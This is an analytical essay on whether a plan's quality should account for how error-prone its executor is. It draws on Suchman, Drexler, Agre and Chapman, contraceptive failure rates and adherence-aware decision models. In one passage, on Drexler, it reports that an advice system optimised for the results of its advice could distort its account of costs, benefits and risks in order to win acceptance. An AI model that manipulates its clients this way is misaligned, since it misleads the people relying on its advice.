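# Whether ease of execution counts as part of a plan's quality

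## Plans, executors and two ways to judge a failure

A plan is a set of steps, possibly with conditions and fallbacks, that one party gives another to carry out for a stated aim. Recipes and directions to the station are plans in this sense. Sometimes a plan fails because the person following it gets one step wrong, and people then disagree about what failed. Some say the plan was bad because it could not survive an ordinary mistake. Others say the plan was good but was carried out badly. This disagreement has practical consequences for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which write plans for people and other programs to carry out. Whoever grades or trains such a system has to decide whether mistakes by the person or program following a plan count against the plan.

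Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, recorded such a case at a photocopier with a computer display that showed instructions one step at a time. Two people wanted four copies of a document of several pages. The display showed an instruction to place all the originals in the document handler, the tray that feeds the machine, but one of them put in only the first page. The sensors detected paper in the tray, the next instruction appeared, the pair pressed start, and the machine made four copies of page one. The user then replaced the first page with the second. The procedure stalled because the program would not continue until the tray was empty, while the pair expected it to copy page two. Older copiers took pages one at a time, and Suchman found no sign that the two had consulted the instruction.

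One can call this plan sound because it named the right action in plain words and would have worked with every page in the tray. One can also call it bad because its designers wrote it for anyone who might use the machine, people bring habits from an old copier to a new one, and the program could not tell a single page from a complete document. Suchman grants that one could easily imagine a test for this particular slip. Both verdicts rest on the same facts. The job would have succeeded if the users had loaded all the pages, and probably also if the designers had added a check. The dispute is over who was responsible for preventing the failure.

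The *planner* is the person or AI system that writes the plan, here the help program and, indirectly, its designers. The *executor* is the person, organisation or program that carries the plan out. A *departure* is any difference between the plan as written and what the executor does, whatever its cause. An *execution error* is a departure that the executor did not intend, or would disown on seeing it. The photocopier user loaded one page deliberately, but this still counts as an execution error because she would presumably have disowned it if someone had pointed to the word "all". Executors also depart from plans because they refuse a step or know better, and such a departure need not be an error.

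A plan can fail even when the executor follows it exactly. Another pair in Suchman's recordings wanted five copies of a bound document. The machine first had to make one loose master copy, so a single sheet came out. The two had done exactly what the display instructed, but they took the single sheet for a failure and stopped, unsure what to do next. A wrong step can't explain why they stopped. The two ways to judge a failure conflict only when the executor did something other than what the planner wrote.

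### AI systems that plan and leave the acting to others

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed a way of using very capable AI that deliberately separates the planner from the executor. He argued for picturing advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, rather than as a single agent that pursues goals in the world. One kind of service produces designs and plans.

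Drexler's worked example is engineering. A client talks with the system about what to build. The system turns the conversation into a technical specification, generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the objectives and constraints, and presents proposals with explanations. People decide what to do with the proposals. Drexler expected senior decision makers to keep that authority even if a system had excellent judgement, because such a system could also suggest excellent options, and because quality matters more than speed in long-range strategy. He made an exception for fast tactical work such as missile defence and financial trading, where he saw strong pressure to let AI systems act directly.

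A service that only proposes plans affects the world through its clients' actions. Suppose someone grades its proposals by how they turn out, and a client accepts one, makes a mistake halfway through and ends up with nothing. The grader can score only the proposal. Marking it down treats the plan as bad. Setting the case aside, or scoring the proposal as if the client had made no mistake, treats the plan as good but badly carried out. Using a simulator does not avoid this choice, because whoever writes it must decide whether the simulated clients make mistakes.

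Both policies have drawbacks. If the executor's errors count, the same plan can get different grades depending on who carries it out, but if they are ignored, a planner is never penalized for plans that nobody can follow. When the grades are used to train the planner, the choice of policy also affects the plans the planner writes later.

Drexler considered a related problem, in which clients may reject a proposal. If developers optimise advice for the results it produces, they also optimise it to win acceptance, since rejected advice has no effect. He expected a system optimised this way to distort its account of costs, benefits and risks. He proposed optimising instead for the results expected if the client applies the advice. The expected value of an outcome, given an action, does not depend on how probable the action is, so this objective does not reward persuasion.

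Suppose one proposal is worth 100 to a client who applies it, and half of all clients accept it. A second is worth 80, and nine in ten accept it. If a rejection counts as zero, the second proposal wins on raw results, 72 to 50. Under Drexler's condition, the first wins, 100 to 80. Now suppose that half of the clients who accept the first proposal make a mistake and get nothing, while everyone who accepts the second carries it out correctly. The first proposal is still worth 100 to a client who does everything right, but it is worth an average of only 50 to the clients who try it. The ranking then depends on which figure the grader uses. Drexler's condition doesn't settle this, because it assumes that the client decides to apply the advice but doesn't specify how well.

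### Plans as programs

Researchers in automated planning had met a version of this problem much earlier, with robots as executors. In *What are plans for?*, a memo from MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Agre and Chapman (1988) distinguished two views of how an executor uses a plan. Each view implies a way of assigning blame when a plan fails, though blame was not the memo's subject.

On the first view, a plan is a program. Agre and Chapman summarize this view as "the planner is smart and the executive is dumb." The planner composes the plan from a fixed stock of primitive actions, such as putting one block on another, and the executor runs it mechanically. The executor has no information about the task beyond the plan. It monitors the conditions the planner specified and makes no substitutions or rearrangements of its own. If it runs into a problem, it stops and returns control to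 the planner.

An executor like this makes no judgements, so nearly every failure can be blamed on the plan. If a robot on its way to fetch a pen meets a closed kitchen door and has no instruction for closed doors, the planner is at fault for the omission. The planner is also at fault if a condition is wrong or a step is too coarse for the machine to perform. The executor is responsible only for mechanical failures, such as a gripper that slips, and even then one can say that the planner should have known the gripper's limits.

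Early practice fits that reading. Suchman describes the program that monitored Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute began to build in the mid-1960s. The program was designed to treat each move as made once the corresponding step of the plan had run. It also added a margin of error to the robot's estimated position at every move, and when the accumulated error grew large enough, it triggered a camera to check the robot's actual position. The engineers knew the robot was inaccurate and considered it their job to allow for that.

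Human executors fitted the scheme less well. NOAH, a planning program that Earl Sacerdoti described in 1977, gave instructions to a human apprentice and asked after each one whether the apprentice had finished. It treated a yes as confirmation that the apprentice had understood the instruction and carried it out successfully, and a no as a request for more detail. If an apprentice made a mistake but honestly answered yes, the program's record of the work would be wrong. Sacerdoti recognized this problem and said that NOAH could not assume its model of the world was correct and would have to question the user at suitable points.

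Planning researchers were still discussing the matter in the 2000s. In the preface to the *Workshop on Plan Execution* (2005), held at the ICAPS conference on automated planning, Sailesh Ramakrishnan wrote that experience with working planners strongly suggested a gap between how planners treat execution while generating a plan and what happens when the plan is run. Yet it was hard to plan without idealising execution. In the volume's first paper, Ella Atkins and Gina Moylan planned how four self-propelled blocks could dock with one another in orbit, and one of their simplifying assumptions was that the blocks always execute their actions accurately.

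### Plans as communication

Agre and Chapman gave four reasons to doubt that plans are programs. Making plans of that kind poses severe computational problems. The world changes in ways that no planner foresees, and the plan needs an impractical amount of detail. Finally, connecting the plan's words to the objects in front of the executor often takes knowledge that a mechanical executor lacks. The point about detail bears most directly on blame. No planner can write down every detail of a realistically complex task, so the executor has to fill some in, and the planner needs an idea of which ones it can rely on that executor to supply.

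They therefore propose a second view, on which a plan is a communication. The executor interprets it as people interpret any remark, using the situation and what both parties know. Their example is the walk of about three blocks from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway. The directions fitted into one sentence: left out of the door to the end of the street, over Essex Street, left up the hill, then the first right. Three people who did not know the area followed them without difficulty, even though Essex Street had no sign near the crossing, a fence forced a short detour, and the walkers had to see for themselves that a driveway was not the "first right". The directions even depended on people disobeying them when necessary, for instance when slush or dangerous-looking strangers filled the street.

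If a walker turns up the driveway, most people would blame the walker, because the planner could reasonably expect anyone following the directions to tell a driveway from a street. But Agre and Chapman remark that experienced direction-givers know alleys can confuse people who are counting turns, so a planner who forgets the alley has made a mistake too. The same directions can therefore be a good plan for one executor and a poor one for another. A delivery robot that cannot recognise a hill would need different directions.

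On this view, an executor can also depart from a plan without making an error. Agre and Chapman watched videotapes of people playing cooperative arcade games, in which one player would often call out "Turn left!" Usually the other player did not turn left at once. She might first have to reach the doorway, or deal with a monster on the right that would otherwise shoot her in the back. One player went past the turning to collect an energy pod and came back. If the only possible turn was to the right, a player might well assume that her partner had said the wrong word, and turn right without comment. Neither player regarded any of this as disobedience. A grader who compared the instruction with the movements on the screen would record many departures, none of which the players would consider errors.

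This evidence is fairly thin. It consists of one route, three walkers and some tapes of skilled players who could all see the same screen. Agre and Chapman called their ideas starting points and said they did not know whether the answers for people must also hold for robots. The photocopier case shows a further limit. The user behaved much like their sensible executor, filling in what to do from experience, and the experience misled her. On the communication view, the designers relied on an understanding she did not share, and she skipped a word that would have corrected her mistake. Both contributed to the failure, but the view gives no rule for deciding how much each contributed.

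Suchman, whose influence Agre and Chapman acknowledged, reached a related position from anthropology. For her, a plan is a resource that people use in deciding what to do, much like a map. The mapmaker leaves out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it and can match it to the map. Vagueness in a plan is therefore not a fault in itself. This makes it hard to grade a plan by reading it, since an omission that looks like a defect may concern something a competent executor can handle without help.

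Drawing on a study by Amerine and Bilmes of science experiments in a third-grade classroom, Suchman also argued that as long as people regard instructions as authoritative, they prefer to explain a bad result without discrediting the instructions. The execution is the obvious place to look, and details that seemed insignificant before may now appear crucial. This habit does not make it wrong to blame the execution, but it is a reason for caution when people reach that verdict easily. Carrying out any instruction involves many actions that the instruction does not mention, and someone who wants to blame one of them usually can.

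*Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, a University of Oslo lecture note (Svein, 2023), quotes a later version of Suchman's argument, from 1987, in which she says that plans control actions no more than a map controls a traveller. This seems right for directions to the subway, but less obviously right for a plan whose author designed it so that the executor's mistakes, and perhaps choices, no longer affect the result.

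That leaves three questions. What does it mean to call a plan good if its results depend on who carries it out? If a planner learns from fallible executors' results to write plans that tolerate their errors, have the plans improved? When does protecting a plan from the executor's mistakes become controlling the executor?

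## A plan's value if followed perfectly and its value to a given executor

Two people who disagree about whether a failed plan was a good one are often estimating different quantities. One has in mind the plan's *ideal value*, the expected result if the executor carries out every step exactly as written. The other has in mind its *executor-relative value*, the expected result given how a particular executor will in fact carry it out. For a plan p and an executor e, V(p, perfect) stands for the ideal value and V(p, e) for the executor-relative value. The difference between them is the *execution gap*:

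G(p, e) = V(p, perfect) − V(p, e)

To calculate V(p, e), the value of plan p to executor e, one multiplies the probability of each thing the executor might do with the plan by its average result, then adds the products. The ideal value is the average result when the executor follows the plan perfectly. Both values average over everything else that might happen, so a result can fall short of the ideal value through bad luck alone, as when a photocopier jams even though the user has loaded every page.

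The gap is usually positive, but the definition does not require it. The arcade player who collected the energy pod before turning left presumably did better than she would have by turning at once, which would make the gap negative in her case.

Vague plans cause a different difficulty. No one can calculate a plan's ideal value unless "exactly as written" means something definite. Agre's directions to the subway, for example, left out both the fence and the driveway. To value such directions, one has to assume a reader who fills in the gaps sensibly, so the supposedly ideal value already depends on some facts about executors. The two values are easiest to separate when the plan spells out its steps.

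### A ten-step example

Suppose a planner is choosing between two plans for the same job, each with ten steps. Plan A is worth 100 if the executor gets every step right and nothing otherwise. Plan B is worth 70 if the executor gets at most two steps wrong and nothing otherwise. B could be a version of the job that spends 30 on spare materials. Anyone who judges the plans by their ideal values, 100 and 70, prefers A.

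Now suppose the executor does each step correctly with probability q, and that an error at one step does not affect the others. Plan A pays only if all ten steps go right:

V(A, q) = 100 × q¹⁰

Plan B also pays in the cases with one error, of which there are ten, and in the cases with two errors, of which there are 45:

V(B, q) = 70 × [q¹⁰ + 10 × q⁹ × (1 − q) + 45 × q⁸ × (1 − q)²]

For an executor who is right 95% of the time, q¹⁰ is 0.5987, so A is worth about 60. The bracketed sum for B is 0.5987 + 0.3151 + 0.0746 = 0.9885, so B is worth 70 × 0.9885, or about 69. At 99%, q¹⁰ rises to 0.9044, so A is worth about 90, while B is worth almost exactly 70.

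| Chance of doing a step correctly | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.7 | 47.4 |
| 90% | 34.9 | 65.1 |
| 95% | 59.9 | 69.2 |
| 96.5% | 70.0 | 69.7 |
| 99% | 90.4 | 70.0 |
| 100% | 100 | 70 |

The order of the plans reverses at a success rate per step just below 96.5%, or about one error in every 28 steps. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the executor is above or below that rate, which few people could say from memory about an apprentice or a piece of software.

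A small execution gap does not make a plan good. At 99%, A has a gap of about 10 and B has almost none, but A is still worth 20 more. A plan to do nothing has no gap. Someone who wants good results from a known executor should therefore compare plans by V(p, e), not by the size of their gaps.

The example assumes that errors are independent and that all steps are equally hard. Experiments with large language models as executors give reason to doubt both assumptions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes tests in which models received the plan and knowledge they needed for a long task, so that only execution could go wrong. Accuracy per step fell as the number of steps rose. The models were also more likely to make a mistake when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models also showed this effect, but letting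 a model reason before it answered reduced it.

Self-conditioning lowers the value of Plan B but not of Plan A. Suppose the executor errs at 5% of steps until its first error and at 20% of steps afterwards. Plan A is still worth 60, because the first error already ruins it. Plan B drops from 69 to about 62, because second and third errors are more likely to follow. Error tolerance is worth less when errors cluster. In an extreme case, an executor gets every step wrong on one day in twenty and makes no mistakes on the other nineteen. Its average accuracy is still 95%, but A is worth 95 and B 66.5.

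Unequal steps have the opposite effect. *LEAD* (2026), which also gave models the solution strategy and tested only execution, found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. If nine of the ten steps never fail and the tenth fails half the time, average accuracy is again 95%, but Plan A is worth 50 and B is worth its full 70. So to choose the better plan for an executor, the planner needs to know where its errors fall and whether one error tends to cause another, as well as its average accuracy.

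### Five properties that people run together

People who call a plan easy to follow may mean any of several properties. *Achievability* is whether the executor can carry out every step. *Ease of execution* is how little skill, effort and attention the plan demands. *Error tolerance* is how much of its value the plan keeps when the executor makes an error. *Recoverability* is how fully the executor can correct an error's effects, and with how little time and effort. *Simplicity* is how few steps, conditions and fallbacks the plan contains.

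Ease and error tolerance are the pair most worth separating, because a plan can have either without the other. Suppose a manager asks a clerk to delete the folder called "accounts-old", which sits next to the only copy of this year's accounts. The plan is very easy because it takes one click, but a click half an inch too low would delete this year's accounts. Now suppose three teams count ballots by hand, each counting every box separately, and recount any box where their totals differ. The work keeps everyone up all night, but a single miscount rarely affects the result.

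A plan can be easy but unachievable. For example, filling in a short form, signing it and handing it in at an office involves no difficult steps, but an applicant can't complete the plan if the office has closed. Conversely, some people can complete a hard rock climb even though nobody finds it easy.

A plan's simplicity is distinct from both its ease of execution and its error tolerance. "Run a marathon in under three hours" is a very simple plan, but most people would find it very hard to carry out. The instructions for a flat-pack wardrobe may run to sixty pictures, but each step takes little more than a screwdriver. Simplifying a plan can also make it less tolerant of errors if it means removing checks and fallbacks. A check for single pages, for example, would have made the photocopier's procedure longer.

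Error tolerance and recoverability are easy to confuse because both limit the harm from an error. A combination padlock has no error tolerance, since one wrong digit keeps it shut, but the user can dial again. When someone sows a lawn by hand, a few badly thrown handfuls of seed hardly matter, but nobody can pick them up again. Recovery also depends on someone noticing the error. The padlock user notices at once. NOAH's apprentice, who honestly reported a botched step as finished, might have been able to repair the work but had no reason to try.

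These properties affect the executor-relative value in different ways. Achievability and ease affect adherence, the probability that the executor does what the plan says at a given step. Error tolerance affects how much the result is worth after an error, and recoverability affects how much of the loss the executor can undo. Simplicity matters mainly through its effect on the other four, so a planner can't assume that a shorter plan is better.

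The distinction also changes what a planner should do about a fallible executor. Plans A and B differ in error tolerance, with ease held fixed. Suppose Plan C yields 90 only if all ten steps are done correctly, but each step is easy enough for the 95% executor to get right 99% of the time. Plan C is then worth 90 × 0.9044, or about 81, to that executor, which is more than B's 69, even though C has no more error tolerance than A.

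### Contraceptives under perfect and typical use

Contraception researchers publish estimates that correspond closely to the two values. The directions for a contraceptive method are a plan, the user is the main executor, and the result is the share of women who become pregnant unintentionally within a year. Trussell (2011), in *Contraceptive failure in the United States*, defined *perfect use* as following the directions correctly and consistently. *Typical use* is actual use, including incorrect and inconsistent use. Because these are failure rates, lower is better, and the execution gap is the typical-use rate minus the perfect-use rate.

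The following rates are unintended pregnancies per 100 women in a year. They come from *Family Planning* (2022), a handbook for health workers that the World Health Organization produced with Johns Hopkins University and the US Agency for International Development.

| Method | Perfect use (mostly US data) | Typical use (mostly US data) | Typical use (developing countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
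| Copper intrauterine device (IUD) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Combined pill | 0.3 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Male condom | 2 | 13 | 5.4 |

The pill and the copper IUD reverse in rank just as Plans A and B do. Under perfect use, the pill's failure rate is half the IUD's, but under typical use in the US it is almost nine times as high. A pill user has to remember a tablet every day and start each new pack on time, whereas an IUD user has little or nothing to remember once a clinician has inserted the device.

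The implant results in 0.2 fewer pregnancies per 100 women than the pill under perfect use, and 6.9 fewer under typical use. The difference under perfect use disappears in the NHS's *How well contraception works at preventing pregnancy* (last reviewed January 2024), which gives rounded success rates. It lists the implant, the IUD and the combined pill all at over 99% under perfect use. Under typical use, the implant and IUD stay above 99% while the pill drops to 91%.

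Trussell points out that the gap depends on two things, how unforgiving a method is of imperfect use and how hard it is to use perfectly. In the terms used here, these are error tolerance and ease of execution. As a simplification, let s be the share of use that is perfect. The typical rate is then a weighted average:

typical = s × perfect + (1 − s) × imperfect

Subtracting the perfect rate from both sides gives:

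typical − perfect = (1 − s) × (imperfect − perfect)

For the pill, the gap between the typical-use and perfect-use failure rates is 6.7 percentage points. If a tenth of use were imperfect, the failure rate for imperfect use would have to be 67 points higher than for perfect use, so mistakes would be rare but would usually lead to pregnancy. If two-thirds of use were imperfect, a difference of 10 points would be enough, and mistakes would be common but much less serious. A pill that still works after a missed day would help most in the first case, and a better reminder in the second. Trussell wrote that couples would benefit from knowing the imperfect-use rate and the share of perfect use, but that neither figure was available. Someone who knows only a plan's ideal value and its average result in practice likewise cannot tell whether to make the steps easier or the errors less harmful.

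The perfect-use figures are also hard to estimate. Trussell called his own figures best guesses for many methods. He gave the pill a very low rate, 0.3%, because studies had found that pregnancies occasionally happen during perfect use. For the copper IUD, he started from the typical-use rate and removed pregnancies that occurred when the device was not known to be in place, on an assumption he called "perhaps-questionable". The pill's lead over the IUD under perfect use is therefore a small difference between two uncertain estimates, while the IUD's lead under typical use is large enough to remain even if the estimates are off by a good deal.

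He also found that nearly all published rates of "method failure", meaning failure despite correct use, were too low because researchers had counted the pregnancies that happened during perfect use but divided by all use, perfect or not. Anyone who estimates a plan's ideal value from records can make the same mistake. Suppose 60 of 100 attempts at a plan are free of errors, and six of those 60 fail anyway. The failure rate under perfect execution is six in 60, or 10%. Dividing by all 100 attempts gives 6%, which is too low.

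Typical-use figures also have problems. Most of Trussell's came from national surveys in which a woman counted as using a method if she considered herself to be using it, so someone who had run out of pills several months earlier could still report being on the pill. "Typical use" therefore combines forgotten tablets, empty packets and deliberate decisions to stop for a while. Whether slips and refusals should both count against a plan is a separate question. Trussell also suspected that women over-report contraceptive use at the time of conception, because a couple can then blame the method for the pregnancy. Uncorrected survey data showed a first-year pregnancy rate of 3.7% for intrauterine contraceptives, far above the rate in clinical trials, although users have almost no opportunity to misuse them. This bias seems to make the plan look worse than it is, the opposite of the habit Suchman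 described, and it is a good reason not to treat the executor's own account of a failure as decisive.

Typical-use rates also average over people who differ. Among women in the US the pill fails much less often than the condom, at 7 against 13, but in the developing-country surveys the two are nearly equal. Differences in how researchers gathered the data may explain part of that change. Rates within the US vary with women's demographic characteristics, according to *Failure Rates for the Most Common Contraceptive Methods Have Improved*, a summary of 2006–2010 survey results from the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation. Choosing a plan by its average result can therefore give many people the wrong one. Suppose half of all executors are right 99% of the time and the other half 90% of the time. Plan B then has the higher average, at about 68 against 63 for Plan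 A, but each person in the more careful half would gain 20 by using A.

Some of this variation would remain even if nobody made mistakes. *Contraceptive effectiveness* (2025), by Chelsea Polis of the Guttmacher Institute and her co-authors, lists three influences on how well a method works: its intrinsic efficacy, how easy it is to use correctly, and characteristics of the user, such as age and whether she has given birth. User characteristics can matter even under perfect use. Trussell estimated that 20% of women who had given birth would become pregnant in a year of using the contraceptive sponge perfectly, against 9% of women who had not. Even a plan's value if followed perfectly may therefore have to specify whom the plan is for.

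A backup protects against an executor's lapse only if the same lapse doesn't remove the backup as well. In slides put online by FIAPAC, an international federation of abortion and contraception professionals, Trussell considers couples who use condoms and spermicide together. Under perfect use, he thinks it reasonable to treat the two methods as working independently, so that one can still prevent pregnancy when the other fails. Under typical use they may not work independently, because people tend to use both or neither.

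Each figure suits a different decision. A chemist who wants to know whether a new pill works needs the perfect-use rate, because the typical rate also reflects missed pills. A health ministry that wants to forecast pregnancies among the million people it expects to supply needs the typical rate. *Contraception and Birth Control Methods*, a page for the general public from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), gives only typical rates: 7% for the pill, 0.1% for the implant and 0.8% for the copper IUD. That is a sensible default for readers about whom the agency knows nothing, but a careful pill user needs both rates to see how much her care lowers her risk of pregnancy.

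A woman choosing a method needs to know the rate she can expect herself, and neither figure is quite that rate. The WHO handbook recommends that women for whom a pregnancy would be especially dangerous, if they are considering a method that demands correct use at every act of sex, think carefully about whether they can use it effectively. Such a woman has to estimate V(p, e) with herself as e, using the published rates only as a starting point.

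## The argument that a plan needing flawless execution is a bad plan

The argument against plans that require flawless execution has three premises. First, people make plans to get a result, and they rely on whoever carries out the plan to produce it. Second, the errors that executors predictably make are facts about the situation. Third, a planner who ignores a foreseeable fact about the situation plans badly. Someone who plans an outdoor wedding in Scotland in October without a tent is partly to blame if rain ruins it. By this argument, someone who gives an error-prone executor a plan that one error will ruin is also partly to blame for the failure, even if every instruction was correct.

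By this argument, a plan that needs flawless execution is a bad choice only when the executor's likely errors make another available plan better. In the ten-step example, Plan A is the better choice for an executor who gets 99% of steps right, and even at 80% it beats doing nothing if there is no Plan B.

### Judging a plan by its results

In *The Execution Trap*, an essay in the *Harvard Business Review*, Roger Martin (2010) attacked a saying popular among executives, that a mediocre strategy well executed is better than a great strategy poorly executed. Martin, then dean of the Rotman School of Management, asked in what sense the second strategy was great if it had not produced good results, which is a strategy's purpose. He wrote that nobody calls a Broadway play brilliant if it closes after a week, or a political campaign brilliant if the other candidate wins.

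He also thought the saying did harm because it let consultants blame their clients' implementation when their advice failed, and then sell the clients help with implementation. In *PTW/PI All-Stars Book Club* (2026), he added that strategists who can blame every failure on execution don't need to make their strategies good.

One objection is that results depend on luck. A play that closes because a blizzard has shut the city's theatres is not a worse play for that reason. An executor who gets 95% of steps right will still fail with Plan B about once in 87 attempts, but choosing B was sensible even then. Martin's claim that only a strategy with exemplary results can be called brilliant is therefore too strong. The argument still holds if we judge a plan by the result expected from its executor, V(p, e), rather than by its actual result. One failure is then some evidence that a plan is bad,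 but not proof.

Planners also don't always want the executor to succeed. A teacher may set an exercise that most pupils will get wrong, so that they learn from correcting it. The exercise is still a good plan by its expected results, because the pupils' errors serve the teacher's aim. The premise only requires judging a plan by the aim the planner actually had.

Martin's own position goes further than the argument needs, and in one respect works against it. As a young consultant he spent some weeks watching Mary, the best teller in her bank branch. The bank's manual told tellers, in effect, to process the transaction and be friendly. Mary had worked out for herself that some customers wanted quick service, some wanted financial advice, and some had come largely for a chat, and she served each kind differently. Martin concluded that employees at every level make choices under constraints,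 as their superiors do, and that nobody can draw a line below which strategy ends and execution begins. In 2026 he was still asking for a definition that would separate the two.

If no line separates strategy from execution, a bad choice at the counter can make a strategy fail as easily as a bad choice at headquarters. One could then say that the strategy failed, but not that the people at the top planned badly, because that requires separating what the planner wrote from what the executor did. This is easier than Martin suggests when the plan is on paper. The bank had a manual, and Mary departed from it. A reader who replied to Martin's 2026 post also offered a rough definition of execution. He had sorted what people call "execution" into five groups, and reported that leaders who complain of an execution problem mostly mean that people know what to do and don't do it.

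Judging plans by results also leaves open what to do about a failure. Rosabeth Moss Kanter, in *Smart Leaders Focus on Execution First and Strategy Second*, agrees with Martin that no strategy is excellent in itself, since implementation can enhance or limit it. But she draws nearly the opposite lesson. When a strategy looks brilliant, she credits the quality of the execution, and in her title she urges leaders to work on that first. Whether it is better to change the plan or improve the executor depends on the resources each would take, a factor missing from both slogans.

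### Errors as facts about the situation

Many departures from plans are like missed pills in that nobody can predict a particular one, but their overall rate is fairly regular. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) collects several cases from other researchers' fieldwork. In one experiment, merchants overrode a data-driven tool's recommendations 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. In warehouses run by the Chinese retailer Alibaba, researchers predicted when packers were more likely than not to reject the recommended box, and changed the recommendation for those orders. Rejections fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

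Unlike the weather, though, people can read a plan, agree to do their part, and try harder. An executor who skips a step she promised to carry out has let somebody down. Calling her lapse a predictable fact about the situation doesn't excuse it, though it may sound like an excuse. A shopkeeper who locks the door at night expects theft and still blames thieves. One can likewise blame an executor for a careless error and the planner for being unprepared for it, unless there is a fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

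A harder problem is that people respond to the plans they carry out, whereas weather does not respond to forecasts. Someone may take less care if she knows a colleague will check her work, and more if she knows she has only one attempt. A planner who assumes that the error rate measured under an old plan will hold for a new one may therefore misjudge the new plan.

Researchers have dealt with only part of this problem. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets the probability that a person takes advice depend on the situation and the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mostly take that probability as given. They accept that trust in an adviser may change with experience, but conjecture that for complex decisions with many stages, a model in which advice and trust adjust to each other at every step would be intractable. The premise is therefore safest for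 errors that persist whatever the plan is, such as forgetting. For errors that the plan encourages or discourages, the planner has to forecast what this executor would do with this plan, and may have little evidence to base the forecast on.

### When ignoring an error is harmless

The claim that ignoring a foreseeable fact is bad planning is false as stated, because every planner has to ignore thousands of foreseeable facts. Guarding against every foreseeable slip would also be a poor policy, because precautions require resources, such as Plan B's spare materials.

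But a planner who works out that her executor errs once in a hundred steps, and therefore picks Plan A, has taken errors into account even if her plan doesn't guard against them. The criticism is fair when the planner never considered the executor's errors and would have chosen a different plan if she had. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet worked out mathematically when that is the case.

They describe the executor's task as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each moment the executor is in one of several states, such as a patient's condition. She chooses an action, receives a reward, and moves to another state, perhaps partly by chance. A *policy* specifies an action for every state, including states that the executor is not supposed to reach, so it amounts to a plan with a fallback for every situation. The executor arrives with a habit, called π_base,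 and the planner recommends a policy, π_alg. What she in fact does is a mixture, the *effective policy*:

π_eff = θ × π_alg + (1 − θ) × π_base

The weight θ is her adherence. In the simplest reading, she follows the recommendation with probability θ at each step and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Most planning software maximises the return of π_alg, as if θ were 1. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet instead maximise the return of π_eff.

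They show that this takes no new kind of mathematics. The planner can write down a second decision process in which the chance of moving from one state to another is a weighted average, with weight θ on the chance under the recommended action and 1 − θ on the chance under the habitual one. The planner averages the rewards with the same weights, then uses ordinary methods to find the best recommendation. In this second process, the executor's lapses are part of the environment, like other chance events, just as they are in the comparison with weather. A planner who knows the executor's habit and adherence therefore can't claim that allowing for lapses is too hard to compute.

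### A plan that does harm at 90% adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's smallest example has five states. The executor starts in State 1 and moves to either State 2 or State 3. From there she moves to State 4 or State 5 and stays permanently. State 4 gives a reward of 1 in every period, State 2 gives 0.1 once, and the others give nothing. The discount factor is 0.5, so each period of delay halves a reward's value. They suggest thinking of State 2 as a new treatment that a doctor is not used to prescribing.

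The doctor habitually goes from State 1 to State 3 and then to State 4. From State 2, her habit would take her to the worthless State 5, but this has never mattered because she never prescribes the new treatment. Under the recommended policy, she would go from State 1 to State 2 and then to State 4. The policy also includes a bad instruction, to go from State 3 to State 5, but nobody who followed the policy would ever reach State 3.

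She reaches State 4 after two periods, so its payments are worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on, which totals 0.5. Passing through State 2 adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Habit is therefore worth 0.50, and the recommendation is worth 0.55 if she always follows it. If she follows it only sometimes, there are four possible outcomes.

| Choice at State 1 | Next choice | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
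| Recommendation | Recommendation | θ² | 0.55 |
| Recommendation | Habit | θ(1 − θ) | 0.05 |
| Habit | Recommendation | (1 − θ)θ | 0 |
| Habit | Habit | (1 − θ)² | 0.50 |

Multiplying each return by its probability and adding gives:

0.55θ² + 0.05θ(1 − θ) + 0.5(1 − θ)² = 0.5 + θ(θ − 0.95)

The advice that is best under perfect execution beats no advice only if θ is greater than 0.95. A doctor who follows it 90% of the time gets a return of 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.05) = 0.455, which is 9% less than she would get without advice. At 50% adherence, the return is 0.275.

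The harm comes from switching partway, since both courses are good if she sees them through. Suppose she decided once, at the start, whether to follow the whole recommendation, and followed it with probability 0.9. Her expected return would be 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.545, which is better than habit. So the plan still beats habit on average if she sometimes rejects it outright, but it can do worse if she starts the new treatment and then reverts to old ways, and the same percentage of adherence can describe either case.

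Part of the harm was easy to avoid by changing the instruction for State 3 so that it leads to State 4, as the doctor's habit already does. The ideal value is still 0.55, because perfect execution never reaches State 3. But the return under partial adherence becomes 0.5 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9), and the break-even point falls from 95% to 90%. At 90% adherence, the corrected plan returns 0.50 and the original 0.455. A comparison by ideal value would still rate the two plans as equally good, because an instruction for what to do after a mistake has no effect on a plan's ideal value.

 

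Even the corrected plan does harm when adherence falls below 90%, because the doctor may start the new treatment and then fall back on a habit that does not suit it. The best advice for her is to carry on as before, although the new treatment would be better if a more consistent doctor gave it.

### How much a planner can lose by assuming perfect adherence

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's Proposition 4.1 generalises the example. For any executor whose adherence is strictly between 0 and 100%, and any amount of loss, there is a decision problem in which recommending the ideal plan returns less than her habit by at least that amount. The proof uses the same five states and moves the discount factor towards 1, so that the future counts almost as much as the present. At a discount factor of 0.99, habit returns about 98.0, the original recommendation at 90% adherence returns about 80.5, and the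 two break even at 99.95% adherence.

In this example, the loss can be arbitrarily large because the total at stake can be, but as a share of what habit returns, the loss never exceeds 2θ(1 − θ), which is 18% at 90% adherence. The proposition also concerns problems built to make the loss large. It shows that a reliable executor does not guarantee that errors will be negligible, but it gives no reason to expect such losses in an ordinary plan.

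Proposition 4.4 supports the planner who ignores errors. For any given problem, the ideal plan remains the best recommendation as long as adherence stays above some threshold below 100%. If several plans tie under perfect execution, this holds for at least one of them; in the five-state example, it holds for the corrected plan but not the original. As adherence falls further, the best recommendation changes in a finite number of jumps. Once habit becomes the best recommendation, it remains so at every lower level of adherence.

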